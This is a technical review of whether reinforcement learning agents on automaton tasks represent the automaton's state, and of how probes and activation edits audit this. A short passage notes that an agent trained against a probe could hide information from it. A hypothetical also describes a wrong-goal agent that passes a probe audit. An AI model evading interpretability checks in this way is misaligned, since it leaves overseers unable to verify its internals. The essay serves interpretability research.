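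The proof works by posing dilemmas. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a certain action leads from one state to another. They give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals: to try the action n times and have it lead there at most k times, or to have it lead there more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. By raising k until the agent switches, the experimenter learns roughly how many successes the agent's policy is tuned to expect, and dividing by n gives an estimate of the probability. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

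√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.11 when n is 51. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at about the predicted rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem assumes they never do.

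The longer goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals about the next step, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with average competence over a set of tests, and adds, more generally, that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

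These results recover the automaton's transition table, but an audit's state probe looks for the automaton's current state. Richens and colleagues give their agent the current state and say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but does not show that they track the rest. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random. It needs to know the relevant probabilities but not the current state, and Cifuentes notes that it may achieve its goal without realising it.

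*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about memory that is closer to what a state probe measures. The agent faces one of several contexts. The context is hidden and stays fixed throughout an episode, but the agent sees everything else. Suppose two contexts lead to the same visible situation but require different actions there. If one policy is nearly optimal in both contexts, the agent's memory at that point must differ between them, because identical memories would produce identical choices.

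The theorem also gives a lower bound on this difference. Let ε be the agent's shortfall from the optimum, ρ the probability that a good policy reaches the shared situation, g the value lost by a wrong action there, and γ^t the discount on rewards after t steps. Each context then has an error term η = ε / (ρ γ^t g). The distance between the two distributions of memory, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least one minus the sum of the two error terms. If a wrong action loses little value, an agent can confuse the contexts and still be nearly optimal, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To show that memory also contains each context's transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues need the further assumption that the agent's memory suffices to estimate its prospects on an extra set of goals designed to test one-step predictions.

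ForkWorld, a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork, illustrates the result. In half the episodes, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and the agent has to find out whether they are by trying them. An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, less than the 50% it would have achieved by guessing an arm and committing to it. Agents with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. A linear probe could not identify which controls were in force when these agents first visited the fork, but it did so correctly at least 97% of the time when they returned after trying an arm.

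These results fit the idea behind the theorem, but they don't test it. The theorem compares an agent with a policy that is optimal for the context, and such a policy passes the fork only once. On that first visit the agent has no information about the context, so no agent can choose well enough in both contexts to meet the theorem's condition. The separation in the probe results comes from later visits, which the theorem does not cover.

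### Why one fixed task is different

None of these theorems applies to an agent trained on a single automaton. The agent has one goal instead of many, so nothing guarantees that its choices reveal the table. It also has only one context, so its memory has no pair of contexts to separate, and the hidden state changes with each symbol instead of staying fixed for the episode.

Yamin and colleagues' reasoning still works for particular automata, though, if the experimenter does the calculation for each one. In parity, "even" and "odd" require opposite symbols at the last step. Let q be the probability that the agent picks the right symbol when it controls that step. At the standard setting, the agent controls the last step half the time and wins half the time when it doesn't, so its success rate is q/2 + 1/4. Dividing by the optimum of 0.75 gives a normalised return of (2q + 1)/3.

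An agent that guesses picks the right symbol half the time (q = 0.5) and scores 0.67, the random-play baseline. To score 0.85, it must pick the right symbol 77.5% of the time, which it can do only if its network has information about the count at that point. A high return on the parity task therefore proves that the agent has most of the state when it picks the symbol, but not that it has the state at earlier steps or in a form that a linear probe can read. In the last-digit task, a score of 0.85 doesn't show whether the agent represents the state at all.

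### An agent with the right state and the wrong goal

An agent could track the right state but pursue the wrong goal, as a hypothetical case shows, though nobody has reported it as an experiment. Suppose an experimenter trains an agent on parity but happens to use only strings of even length. In these strings, whenever the number of 1s is even, so is the number of 0s, and vice versa. An agent that aims for an even number of 0s therefore earns the same rewards as one that aims for an even number of 1s, and no amount of training on these strings will favour one over the other.

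On strings of odd length, an even number of 0s leaves an odd number of 1s, so the two goals conflict. An agent that pursues even 0s always loses when it controls the last step, because it makes the number of 0s even. It wins half the time when the last symbol is random. The two cases are equally likely, so its success rate is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 25%, compared with an optimum of 75%.

At even lengths, the result of a state probe depends on how the agent keeps its count. The agent might count 1s and use the length of the string to work out which total of 1s leaves an even number of 0s. The probe would then read the state perfectly and the return would be optimal, so the audit would count the task as solved. An activation edit would not expose the problem either. At even lengths both goals require the same last symbol in each state, so the agent would respond to the edit as the automaton's table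 predicts.

The agent might instead count 0s. After an even number of symbols, the counts of 0s and 1s are both even or both odd, but after an odd number, one is even and the other odd. The relation between the agent's count and the automaton's state therefore reverses at every step, and a linear probe fitted to all steps together could not read the state reliably from the count of 0s. The audit could then report a perception gap even though the agent scores perfectly and has all the information it needs for the strings it trained on. A probe fitted only at the last step, where the number of earlier symbols is always odd, would read the state perfectly, but neither result would reveal the agent's goal.

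The return on odd-length strings would immediately show which of the two goals the agent had learned. A success rate of 25% is well below the 50% of random play, which suggests that the agent counts accurately but uses the count to produce the wrong outcome. Allchin avoids this ambiguity by training on strings of both odd and even length. The probe episodes had lengths of 16, 32 and 64, all even, so the probe data alone could not have distinguished the two goals.

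Such cases are easier to look for here than in CoinRun because the automaton is known. An experimenter can write down a second automaton that agrees with the first on every training string, calculate how often an agent pursuing it would succeed on other strings, and compare that rate with the trained agent's actual success rate. This tests only the alternatives the experimenter thinks of.

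## Predicting failure from the transition table

Training several agents on every task makes an audit slow, so it would help to know in advance which tasks agents are likely to fail. Allchin proposes treating it as a warning sign when no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. The experimenter already has the transition table and can check this at a glance. In a test on random automata, agents failed to acquire the state about twice as often when the table had this property. The preprint's explanation for this pattern is less convincing than the pattern itself.

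### Automata that never merge states

Parity and "last digit is 0" have the same number of states, the same optimum and the same random-play score, but their tables differ.

| Task | Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | even | odd |
| Parity | odd | odd | even |
| Last digit is 0 | last digit 0 | last digit 0 | last digit 1 |
| Last digit is 0 | last digit 1 | last digit 0 | last digit 1 |

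In the last-digit task, each symbol leads to the same state from either row. In parity, each symbol takes the two states to two different states. Parity therefore has a permutation automaton, one in which every symbol rearranges the states without merging any. A table describes a permutation automaton if each symbol's column contains every state exactly once. The table for divisibility by 3 passes this test, since its columns read 0, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 2. The tables for all other odd numbers also pass. Those for even numbers fail because appending a 0 merges states. In divisibility by 6, for example, it takes both remainder 0 and remainder 3 to remainder 0.

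Mergers make a task easier because the agent no longer has to remember the differences between the histories they merge. In the last-digit task, one symbol merges all earlier histories, so the agent can work out the state from that symbol alone. A permutation automaton has no mergers. Radionova and Okhotin (2023) note in *Sweeping Permutation Automata* that its current state and the last symbol determine its previous state. Two strings that lead to different states will therefore still do so after the same symbols are appended to both. If an agent miscounts one symbol, its count stays wrong until another error happens to correct it.

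The strings that a permutation automaton accepts form a group language. The name comes from algebra, where a group is a set of operations that each have another operation in the set to reverse them. Here the operations are rearrangements of the states. Repeating any symbol enough times returns the automaton to the state it was in before the repetitions, so every accepted string can be extended to longer and longer accepted strings. A finite list of passwords is therefore never a group language.

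Counters are the simplest case, but in other group languages the order of the symbols matters. An example in *Group separation strikes back* (2022) has three states. The letter *a* swaps states 1 and 2, and *b* swaps states 1 and 3. From state 1, the string *ab* leads to state 2 and *ba* leads to state 3, so an agent that only counted the letters could not tell which state it had reached.

Redundant states can hide the property. Suppose the parity table has two copies of "odd", where a 0 switches between the copies and a 1 leads from either copy back to "even". The symbol 1 now merges two states, so the table fails the check even though the rule is still parity. Minimising the table first fixes this because, as Radionova and Okhotin point out, the minimal automaton of a group language is always a permutation automaton. Of Allchin's 153 random automata, only the ten with equivalent reachable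 states could have been misclassified this way.

### Control leverage

Permutation structure alone doesn't make a task hard. For strings of one repeated letter, the rule "even length" has a two-state permutation automaton, and transformers can apply it to strings longer than those in training. Allchin takes this example from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), which develops a theory of when transformers can handle longer inputs and tests it on algorithmic and formal-language tasks. Divisibility by 3 also has a permutation automaton, yet reinforcement learning agents often master it.

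The preprint therefore adds a second ingredient, control leverage, which the experimenter computes from the oracle:

L = (optimal − random) / (full control − random)

Here "optimal" is the best success rate under partial control. For parity, L = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Larger counters have lower leverage, at 0.43 for divisibility by 5 and 0.33 for divisibility by 11. A model of a software workflow with permanent success and failure states has leverage 0.71.

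An earlier version of the preprint combined the two properties into one rule, which predicted that a task would be hard if it had a permutation automaton and low leverage. That version counted a task as hard if extra training on the true state raised the agent's return by at least 0.20. The rule fit all 15 catalogue tasks, in that every hard task had a permutation automaton with a leverage of 0.50 or less and no easy task did. But only two permutation automata in the catalogue have leverage above 0.50 (0.52 and 0.54), so the catalogue provides little evidence about where the cut-off should be.

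One training experiment suggests that control does matter. Allchin added a third symbol to the divisibility-by-5 automaton. This symbol leaves the remainder unchanged, so an agent at remainder 0 can stay there whenever it has control. The automaton still never merges states, but its leverage rises from 0.43 to 0.52. Average normalised return rose from 0.50 to 0.89, with three training runs for each version. The extra symbol also makes a third of the random symbols harmless, however, so leverage may not be the only cause of the improvement.

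### How random symbols dilute credit

The proposed explanation for the trouble with permutation automata is that training has difficulty assigning credit, meaning attributing the final reward to an earlier choice. If success is equally likely whichever symbol the agent writes, the training algorithm can't learn anything from that choice.

Random symbols produce this situation in parity. Suppose the agent writes a symbol early and a later symbol is random. The random symbol makes the final count equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent wrote. Unless the agent reacts to the random symbol, its early choice doesn't affect its average reward.

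In divisibility by 3, the effect fades more slowly. At the end of the string, the chances of success from remainders 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 0. With one random symbol to go, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With two to go, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and with three, they are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The largest difference between these chances halves with each additional symbol. An early choice affects the reward only through the remainder it leads to, so its influence can't exceed that difference.

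Allchin turns this reasoning into an upper limit on the credit that an early choice receives. The expected adjustment from a choice is at most half the difference in success probability between its best and worst symbols, multiplied by the average sensitivity of the agent's choice to its network's parameters. Each later random symbol then averages the chances of success over several rearrangements of the states. Rearranging a list of numbers doesn't change how spread out they are, and averaging different rearrangements can only narrow the spread. If the agent controls a step and s steps follow it, the expected contribution of that step to training is therefore at most

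B · √|Q| · (p + (1 − p)σ)^s

Here B is an upper limit on the average sensitivity, |Q| is the number of states, p is again the probability that the agent controls a step, and σ is the largest share of the spread that can remain after one random symbol. A later step multiplies the spread by at most 1 if the agent controls it and by at most σ if the symbol is random. The bracketed term is the average of these two factors. The limit is useful only if σ is below 1. The even-length rule has only one symbol, so a random draw adds no uncertainty, σ is 1, and the spread does not shrink.

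In parity, σ is 0 because a single random symbol removes the whole difference between "even" and "odd". With p = 0.5 and ten steps left, the last factor is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, which is the probability that the agent controls all ten steps. For the first symbol of a 32-symbol string, the factor is less than one in a billion.

The derivation assumes that the agent's later choices depend neither on the choice in question nor on any symbol that follows it. An untrained agent that picks symbols at random meets this condition, so the limit applies at the start of training. The limit need not hold for an agent that reacts to what it sees. Suppose three steps remain in parity and the agent controls the first and the third. If it always writes 0 at the third, the random middle symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent wrote first. If it repeats the middle symbol instead, the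 two copies cancel out and its first choice decides the outcome. The agent only has to remember one symbol to do this, not the count. Allchin therefore calls the mechanism a local bottleneck and doesn't claim that sparse reward can never teach the state.

### Testing the explanation on larger counters

A calculation of σ for every odd divisor k shows that fading credit is no worse for larger counters. Trained agents nevertheless recover a smaller share of the state as k grows, so fading credit doesn't seem to be what makes counters hard. The calculation is not Allchin's; the preprint gives σ only for parity and for k = 5.

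*Mixing time of the Chung–Diaconis–Graham random process* (Eberhard and Varjú, 2020) analyses a process that repeatedly doubles a number, adds a random step and keeps the remainder. A divisibility counter reading random binary digits follows the same process, with steps of 0 or 1. The paper breaks a distribution into waves around the circle of remainders. For steps of 0 or 1, its product formula implies that each random digit multiplies the amplitude of a wave with j complete cycles by |cos(πj/k)|. The wave with a single cycle shrinks least, so σ = cos(π/k). The table gives the factors for p = 0.5.

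| k | σ | Factor for each later step | Factor for ten later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The limit on credit therefore gets looser as the counter grows. With ten steps left and k of 5 or more, multiplying the factor by √|Q| takes the limit above B/2. The credit for any choice is already at most B/2, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. So the limit rules out nothing for these counters, which are the ones agents find hardest.

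σ gives only an upper limit on how much credit survives, and it greatly overstates how long credit lasts. After one random digit, the wave with one cycle becomes a wave with two, which the next digit usually shrinks faster. The remaining influence can be counted directly. If r random digits are still to come, there are 2^r equally likely endings, and the number that make the complete number divisible by k is 2^r/k, rounded down or up depending on the current remainder. The chances of success from two remainders therefore differ by at most 1/2^r, and for some pairs by exactly that. With four digits to come, 5 or 6 of the 16 endings succeed when k is 3, and 1 or 2 succeed when k is 11, so the largest difference is 1/16 in both cases.

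The influence left after r random steps is thus 2^−r for every odd k, which agrees with the halving that Allchin found with the oracle. Eberhard and Varjú show that, with steps of −1, 0 or 1, the remainder becomes almost uniformly random after about 1.01 × log₂ k steps for almost all odd k. Even a much larger counter would therefore take only slightly more steps to lose its information about the past. Fading credit, measured by either the upper limit or the exact influence, doesn't explain why agents do worse on divisibility by 11 than on divisibility by 3.

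The last-digit task is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. One random symbol erases the effect of every earlier choice, just as in parity, yet agents learn the task easily. The table below compares the influence that remains under random play with the classification in the earlier version of the preprint.

| Task | Influence after 1 random symbol | Influence after 4 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
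| Parity | 0 | 0 | hard |
| Last digit is 0 | 0 | 0 | easy |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | easy |
| Divisible by 11 | 0.50 | 0.06 | hard |
| No three 0s in a row | 1 | 0.81 | easy |

Lasting influence may well make a task easier, as in the bottom row, where three consecutive 0s cause permanent failure. But influence fades as fast in some easy tasks as in the hard ones. Allchin answers that in tasks like the last-digit one, mergers keep erasing old symbols, so the agent needs to remember only recent ones. That is reasonable, but it shifts the explanation from credit to memory.

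Memory also seems to be the main difficulty in parity. An agent that knows the count can make any early choices, so it loses nothing if they earn no credit. It still has to learn to count, and it could learn this from its last choice, where s = 0 and credit has not faded. But the correct last symbol is 0 in about half of episodes and 1 in the other half, so the learning updates cancel out if nothing inside the network varies with the count yet. The preprint acknowledges that late choices can shape the network's memory, but the limit on early credit doesn't describe how.

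The last choice may also explain the effect of size. With one digit left, the agent can reach 0 only from remainder 0, by writing a 0, or from remainder (k − 1)/2, by writing a 1. If all remainders are equally common, the last choice can affect the outcome in two thirds of episodes when k is 3, but in only 18% when k is 11. The agent would therefore get its clearest feedback less often as the counter grows. Allchin's experiments don't test this conjecture.

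### The test on 153 random automata

The best evidence for the warning sign doesn't depend on any explanation of it. Allchin generated random tables with 3 to 7 states and 2 or 3 symbols, and kept only tasks that passed the oracle's filter. Permutation automata are rare among such tables. With four states, a random column contains every state exactly once with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%, so the chance that both columns of a two-symbol table do is less than 1%. To get enough of them, Allchin sampled by category, collecting 65 permutation automata with low leverage, 38 with high leverage, and 50 automata that merge states.

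The predictions came from the transition tables alone, before any training. The agents were GRUs trained for 6,000 iterations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a stronger algorithm than A2C. The results table shows how often there was a perception gap, with average recovery below 0.5.

| Category | Automata | Perception gaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, low leverage | 65 | 56 | 86% |
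| Permutation, high leverage | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Not permutation | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 153 | 106 | 69% |

Gaps occurred on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others, an odds ratio of 7.6. Of the automata that this warning sign flags, 83% have a gap (precision; 95% confidence interval 75% to 89%). It flags 81% of the automata that have gaps (recall).

The result is fairly stable. Precision on an initial batch of 33 automata was 19 out of 23, nearly the same as on the full set. Allchin also trained another type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), on that batch, and it had gaps on 22 of the 24 automata where the GRU had them. An earlier version of the preprint, which used three training runs instead of five on each of the other 120 automata, reported gaps on 89 of the 103 permutation automata instead of 86. Other probes and recovery cut-offs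 give precisions between 0.75 and 0.96.

The warning sign's precision of 0.83 is only 14 percentage points higher than that of a rule that flags every automaton. Because gaps are so common in this sample, that rule would have a precision of 0.69, and it would miss none of them.

The warning sign also mostly predicts agents that do badly overall, not agents that earn high reward without the state. Only two of the 106 perception gaps come with a normalised return of at least 0.85, so checking the return after training would have caught nearly all of these failures. Agents fell short of 0.85 on 125 automata, of which 104 had perception gaps and 21 had planning gaps. Flagging every return below 0.85 would therefore have the same precision as the warning sign, 0.83, and a recall of 0.98. The advantage of the table is that an experimenter can check it before training.

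The recall of 0.81 depends heavily on the sampling. Low-leverage permutation automata make up 42% of the sample but only about 1% of random automata that pass the filter. In a population where nearly all automata merge states, most gaps would occur on automata that the sign doesn't flag. If permutation automata of both kinds made up 2% of a population and gaps occurred at the rates in the table, recall would be only about 0.04. Precision would stay at about 0.83, but this would be a larger improvement over the base rate because only about 41% of automata would have gaps.

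The leverage cut-off failed on the new automata. The original rule treated only the 65 low-leverage permutation automata as risky, and these account for 56 of the 106 gaps, a recall of 0.53. Agents also had gaps on 30 of the 38 high-leverage permutation automata, which the rule classed as easy. Agents therefore had gaps on 86% of the low-leverage group and 79% of the high-leverage group. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the sample gives little reason to think the cut-off separates harder permutation automata from easier ones. Allchin dropped the cut-off and now treats leverage only as a rough guide to how severe the problem is within the permutation class. Even that is uncertain, because the supporting evidence comes mainly from the catalogue's counters, where leverage falls as the number of states rises.

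Agents also had gaps on two in five of the automata that merge states, even though these lack the warning sign. Fading credit mostly does not explain these 20 cases, because early choices keep their influence in them. Allchin looked for other structural differences: the greatest number of steps between any two states, the smallest set of states into which a string can merge all the others, and the speed at which random symbols mix the states. None of these separated the 20 automata with gaps from the rest. The preprint describes these cases as a mixture of agents that earn high reward without a readable state and agents that failed to learn. High returns are rare among the gaps, so most of the 20 agents probably failed to learn.

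## What probes and activation edits can establish

Allchin's count of 106 perception gaps depends on a linear probe that failed to read the state. In most research with probes, wrong labels could explain such a failure. To probe a language model for grammar, for example, people or software must label the examples and may make mistakes. With an automaton, the labels come from the table, so they are exact and unlimited.

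Even with exact labels, a probe's result can be ambiguous. A probe can succeed by computing the state from other information in the activations, or fail because the network stores the state in a form the probe can't detect. Even a correct reading doesn't show that the agent uses the state when it chooses a symbol.

### How much of the work the probe does

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are arbitrary, ELMo's activations should not encode them, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's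 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech about equally well. But the large neural probe can also memorise almost any set of tags, so its success reveals little about ELMo. The linear probe's success is better evidence, although that probe also memorised many of the random tags.

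This control task does not transfer well to automata, which have only a few symbols instead of thousands of words. Suppose the control task for parity labels every 0 "odd" and every 1 "even". If the activations contain the latest symbol, a linear probe can score 100% on these labels. A probe that reads the true count 95% of the time would then have a selectivity of −5 points, even though the network holds the count. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a similar objection for language, because fixed random tags can create a trivial task that rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the control ranked one method as least selective after the paper's other tests had ranked it as most selective. The paper therefore also questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

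A better control for sequences keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations from the same position, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for language models. A probe that relies only on position will do equally well on the shuffled labels. Position can also reveal an automaton's state. Every episode begins in the start state, so a probe that detects the first step can identify the state there without using the agent's memory. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for both the probe's final accuracy and the effort it needs.

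Allchin lists a control-task check among the safeguards but gives selectivity figures only for language models. Without those figures for the random automata, the successful readings are more doubtful than the failures. A probe that computed too much of the state itself would make agents appear to hold states they had not computed, which would hide perception gaps rather than create them.

### Probing on strings the agent did not steer

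An agent's own behaviour can also inflate its recovery score. Suppose the agent steers a four-state automaton so that it spends 45% of steps in state A, 45% in B, and 5% each in C and D. The network distinguishes A from B but represents C exactly like A, and D exactly like B. On the agent's own episodes, a probe is right 90% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing A, so recovery is 0.82. On random strings that visit the four states equally often, a probe can be right at most 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and recovery falls to 0.33. The network therefore passes Allchin's cut-off of 0.5 only on its own episodes.

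Something similar happened on real tasks. For agents trained on divisibility by 5, recovery fell from 0.48 on their own episodes to 0.26 on random play. Unvisited states probably don't explain the drop, because agents on the random automata visited at least 93% of the states on average, though they visited some much more often than others.

An agent can also fail a probe on random play even though it plays perfectly in its own episodes. The parity player described earlier would fail because it counts only the 1s since its last choice. An audit needs results from both random play, which tests whether the agent can track the state on any string, and the agent's own episodes, which test whether it tracks the state on the strings it actually produces.

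### Checks on the 153 automata

Allchin read all the trained agents again using a neural probe with one hidden layer, then used both probes on random play. The table gives the number of perception gaps under each method. Precision is again the share of permutation automata that have a gap, and the last column gives the share for all 153 automata.

| Probe and strings | Gaps | Original 106 that remain | Precision | Share of all automata |
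|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, agent's own episodes | 106 | 106 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Neural, agent's own episodes | 103 | 103 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Linear, random play | 112 | 102 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Neural, random play | 109 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The neural probe removed only three gaps, all on automata that merge states. It should have removed many if agents often stored the state in a simple form that a linear probe can't read. With the linear probe, random play added ten gaps and removed four. It also made the warning sign more precise, but the difference between precision and the overall share grew only from 14 to 17 percentage points, because gaps became more common too.

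The recovery cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so Allchin varied it from 0.3 to 0.7. The number of gaps on the agents' own episodes rose from 86 to 116, and the warning sign's precision rose from 0.75 to 0.87. Most of this rise is automatic, since a higher cut-off produces more gaps on every kind of automaton. The warning sign's advantage over flagging every automaton shrank from 19 to 11 points. The link between permutation automata and perception gaps therefore doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, but the verdicts do for 30 automata, about a fifth of the sample, whose average recovery lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

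### What a failed reading leaves open

A network with a perception gap can still contain some information about the state. The divisibility-by-5 agents, for example, fall just below the cut-off, with an average recovery of 0.48, but hold a good deal of information about the remainder. Partial recovery may also reflect a coherent but coarser version of the task.

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, found coarser versions of minimal automata in recurrent networks trained with labelled examples to recognise about 500 different rules. They tried to read the state of each rule's minimal automaton from the network's activations. Accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the automata grew, and neural probes did no better than linear ones. Accuracy improved when they merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". For example, in a rule for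 simple email addresses, the network seemed to use the same representation for two stretches of letters in different parts of the address.

Merging states always makes a probe's task easier, but the team's mergers improved accuracy more than random ones did. This doesn't show that the distinctions between the merged states were unnecessary. For any two states in a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that truly merged them would misclassify some strings. It would therefore be useful for an audit to report which states the probe confuses. Two agents with a recovery of 0.4 might have different weaknesses if one confuses a single pair of states and the other makes errors everywhere.

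A probe can also fail because the experimenter's labels for the state don't match how the network encodes it. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello, and it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Linear probes that tried to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A neural probe reduced the error to 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

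In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board after all. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%. Because the players alternate, the way one set of labels maps to the other reverses at every move, and a single linear probe can't represent that reversal. A linear probe would fail on the hypothetical parity agent that counts 0s for the same reason.

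Allchin's neural probe makes this explanation less likely for the random automata, but it doesn't exclude more complicated forms. Each probe learned from roughly 4,700 to 11,800 steps and read only the layer just before the choice of symbol. More data, a larger probe or another layer might reveal more. But a larger probe would not settle the matter because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A perception gap is therefore a claim about how accessible the state is to a particular type of probe.

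Activations can also influence a choice when a probe can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the prediction. An experimenter therefore has to change the activations and observe what happens to find out whether an agent uses the state.

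### Changing the state inside the network

Othello-GPT gave an unusually clear result. Nanda and colleagues shifted its activations along the probe's directions to make a disc appear to belong to the other player, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, which shows that the network used the representation the probe had found.

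But the network may have ways to find legal moves besides using its board representation. Late in the game, it often determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, so an agent can use a represented state while also relying on other information. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compared the internal representations of a wider range of models and reported further support for the board representation.

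Othello-GPT had much better feedback for learning its state than Allchin's agents do. It received a correction after every move, and the legal moves depend directly on the board. Allchin's agents receive only one reward, at the end of a string. The success of activation edits in Othello-GPT therefore gives little reason to expect that they will work in Allchin's agents.

Allchin tested edits on seven agents that had received extra training to name the true state. Editing an agent's activations towards another state changed its preferred symbol to the one the table predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent. Random edits of the same size did so in 0% to 21%. The lowest rate for state edits was higher than the highest rate for random edits, so the method can detect a state in use. However, the edit may often fail to change an agent's choice even when the agent uses the state.

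In five agents trained from reward alone on the rule "ends with 101", state edits produced the predicted symbol in 4% to 47% of cases, and random edits did so in 4% to 7%. Three of the agents responded more to the state edit than to a random one, and the other two did not. The strongest response lies within the range for agents trained with state labels, so at least some agents trained only by reward let the readable state influence their choices. Five agents on one task are too few to show how common this is. Allchin reports no edits for the 153 random automata.

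A weak response to an edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the state, because the edit may have been in the wrong place. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) examines this problem in small transformers that predict closing brackets. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The experimenter can compute the true nesting depth at every position, just as with an automaton's state. A probe could estimate the depth fairly well, but removing the depth direction from the activations did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the link through which the network looked up the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by one.

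The transformers did use the nesting structure they represented, but only in a place that the earlier edits had barely affected, which is why those edits seemed to show that it went unused. When the team removed the probe's directions at the point that determines which earlier bracket the network looks up, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which examines a probe of truthfulness in a language model. The features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

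The bracket experiments also show why edits should be compared with random ones. Removing two random directions from the activations lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, while removing the two most closely aligned with a probe for distance between brackets did not lower it. A large change after an edit can therefore reflect general damage. Allchin's measure is less vulnerable to this because it requires the agent to switch to the predicted symbol, but with only two symbols to choose from, a disturbed agent will sometimes do so by chance.

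Training an agent on a probe's labels changes what the probe can show. Allchin's seven label-trained agents were trained directly to make the state readable, so a successful probe shows only that this training worked. It doesn't show that they learned the state from reward or that they use it, which is why the edits were needed. A developer who added a probe's accuracy to an agent's reward would face the same problem, since the agent could make the state more readable without making better choices. If the developer penalised a reading instead, the agent might keep the information in a form that the probe misses. Either way, an audit would need edits and a new probe that played no part in training.

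### When the state is readable but the play is poor

Probes are most useful for distinguishing agents with similar scores. Across nine of Allchin's tasks on which agents fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, the probe gap ranged from 0.03, about chance, to 0.65. On the rule "ends with 1000", agents had a probe gap of 0.62 but a normalised return of only 0.41. These measurements show only that a probe can read the state and that the agents choose poorly. The name "planning gap" also suggests that an agent knows the state but can't work out what to do with it, which the measurements don't establish.

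An agent may be using the state even though its choices never change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains this by distinguishing the scores that a network gives to its options from the option with the highest score. Let Z be the right answer, R the network's final activations, S the scores that it computes from them, and Ẑ the highest-scoring option. If H measures the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, then

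H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any, so the scores may contain information that is missing from the final choice.

In divisibility by 3 with one step left, the right symbol is 0 at remainder 0 and 1 at remainder 1. Suppose the agent always gives the symbol 0 a score of 2.0, and gives the symbol 1 a score of 1.0 at remainder 0 and 1.9 at remainder 1. It always prefers 0, so it is wrong at remainder 1. An edit from remainder 0 to remainder 1 would raise the score for 1 by 0.9 without changing the preferred symbol, so Allchin's measure would record no effect. Recording the change in scores as well would show that the agent partly uses the state.

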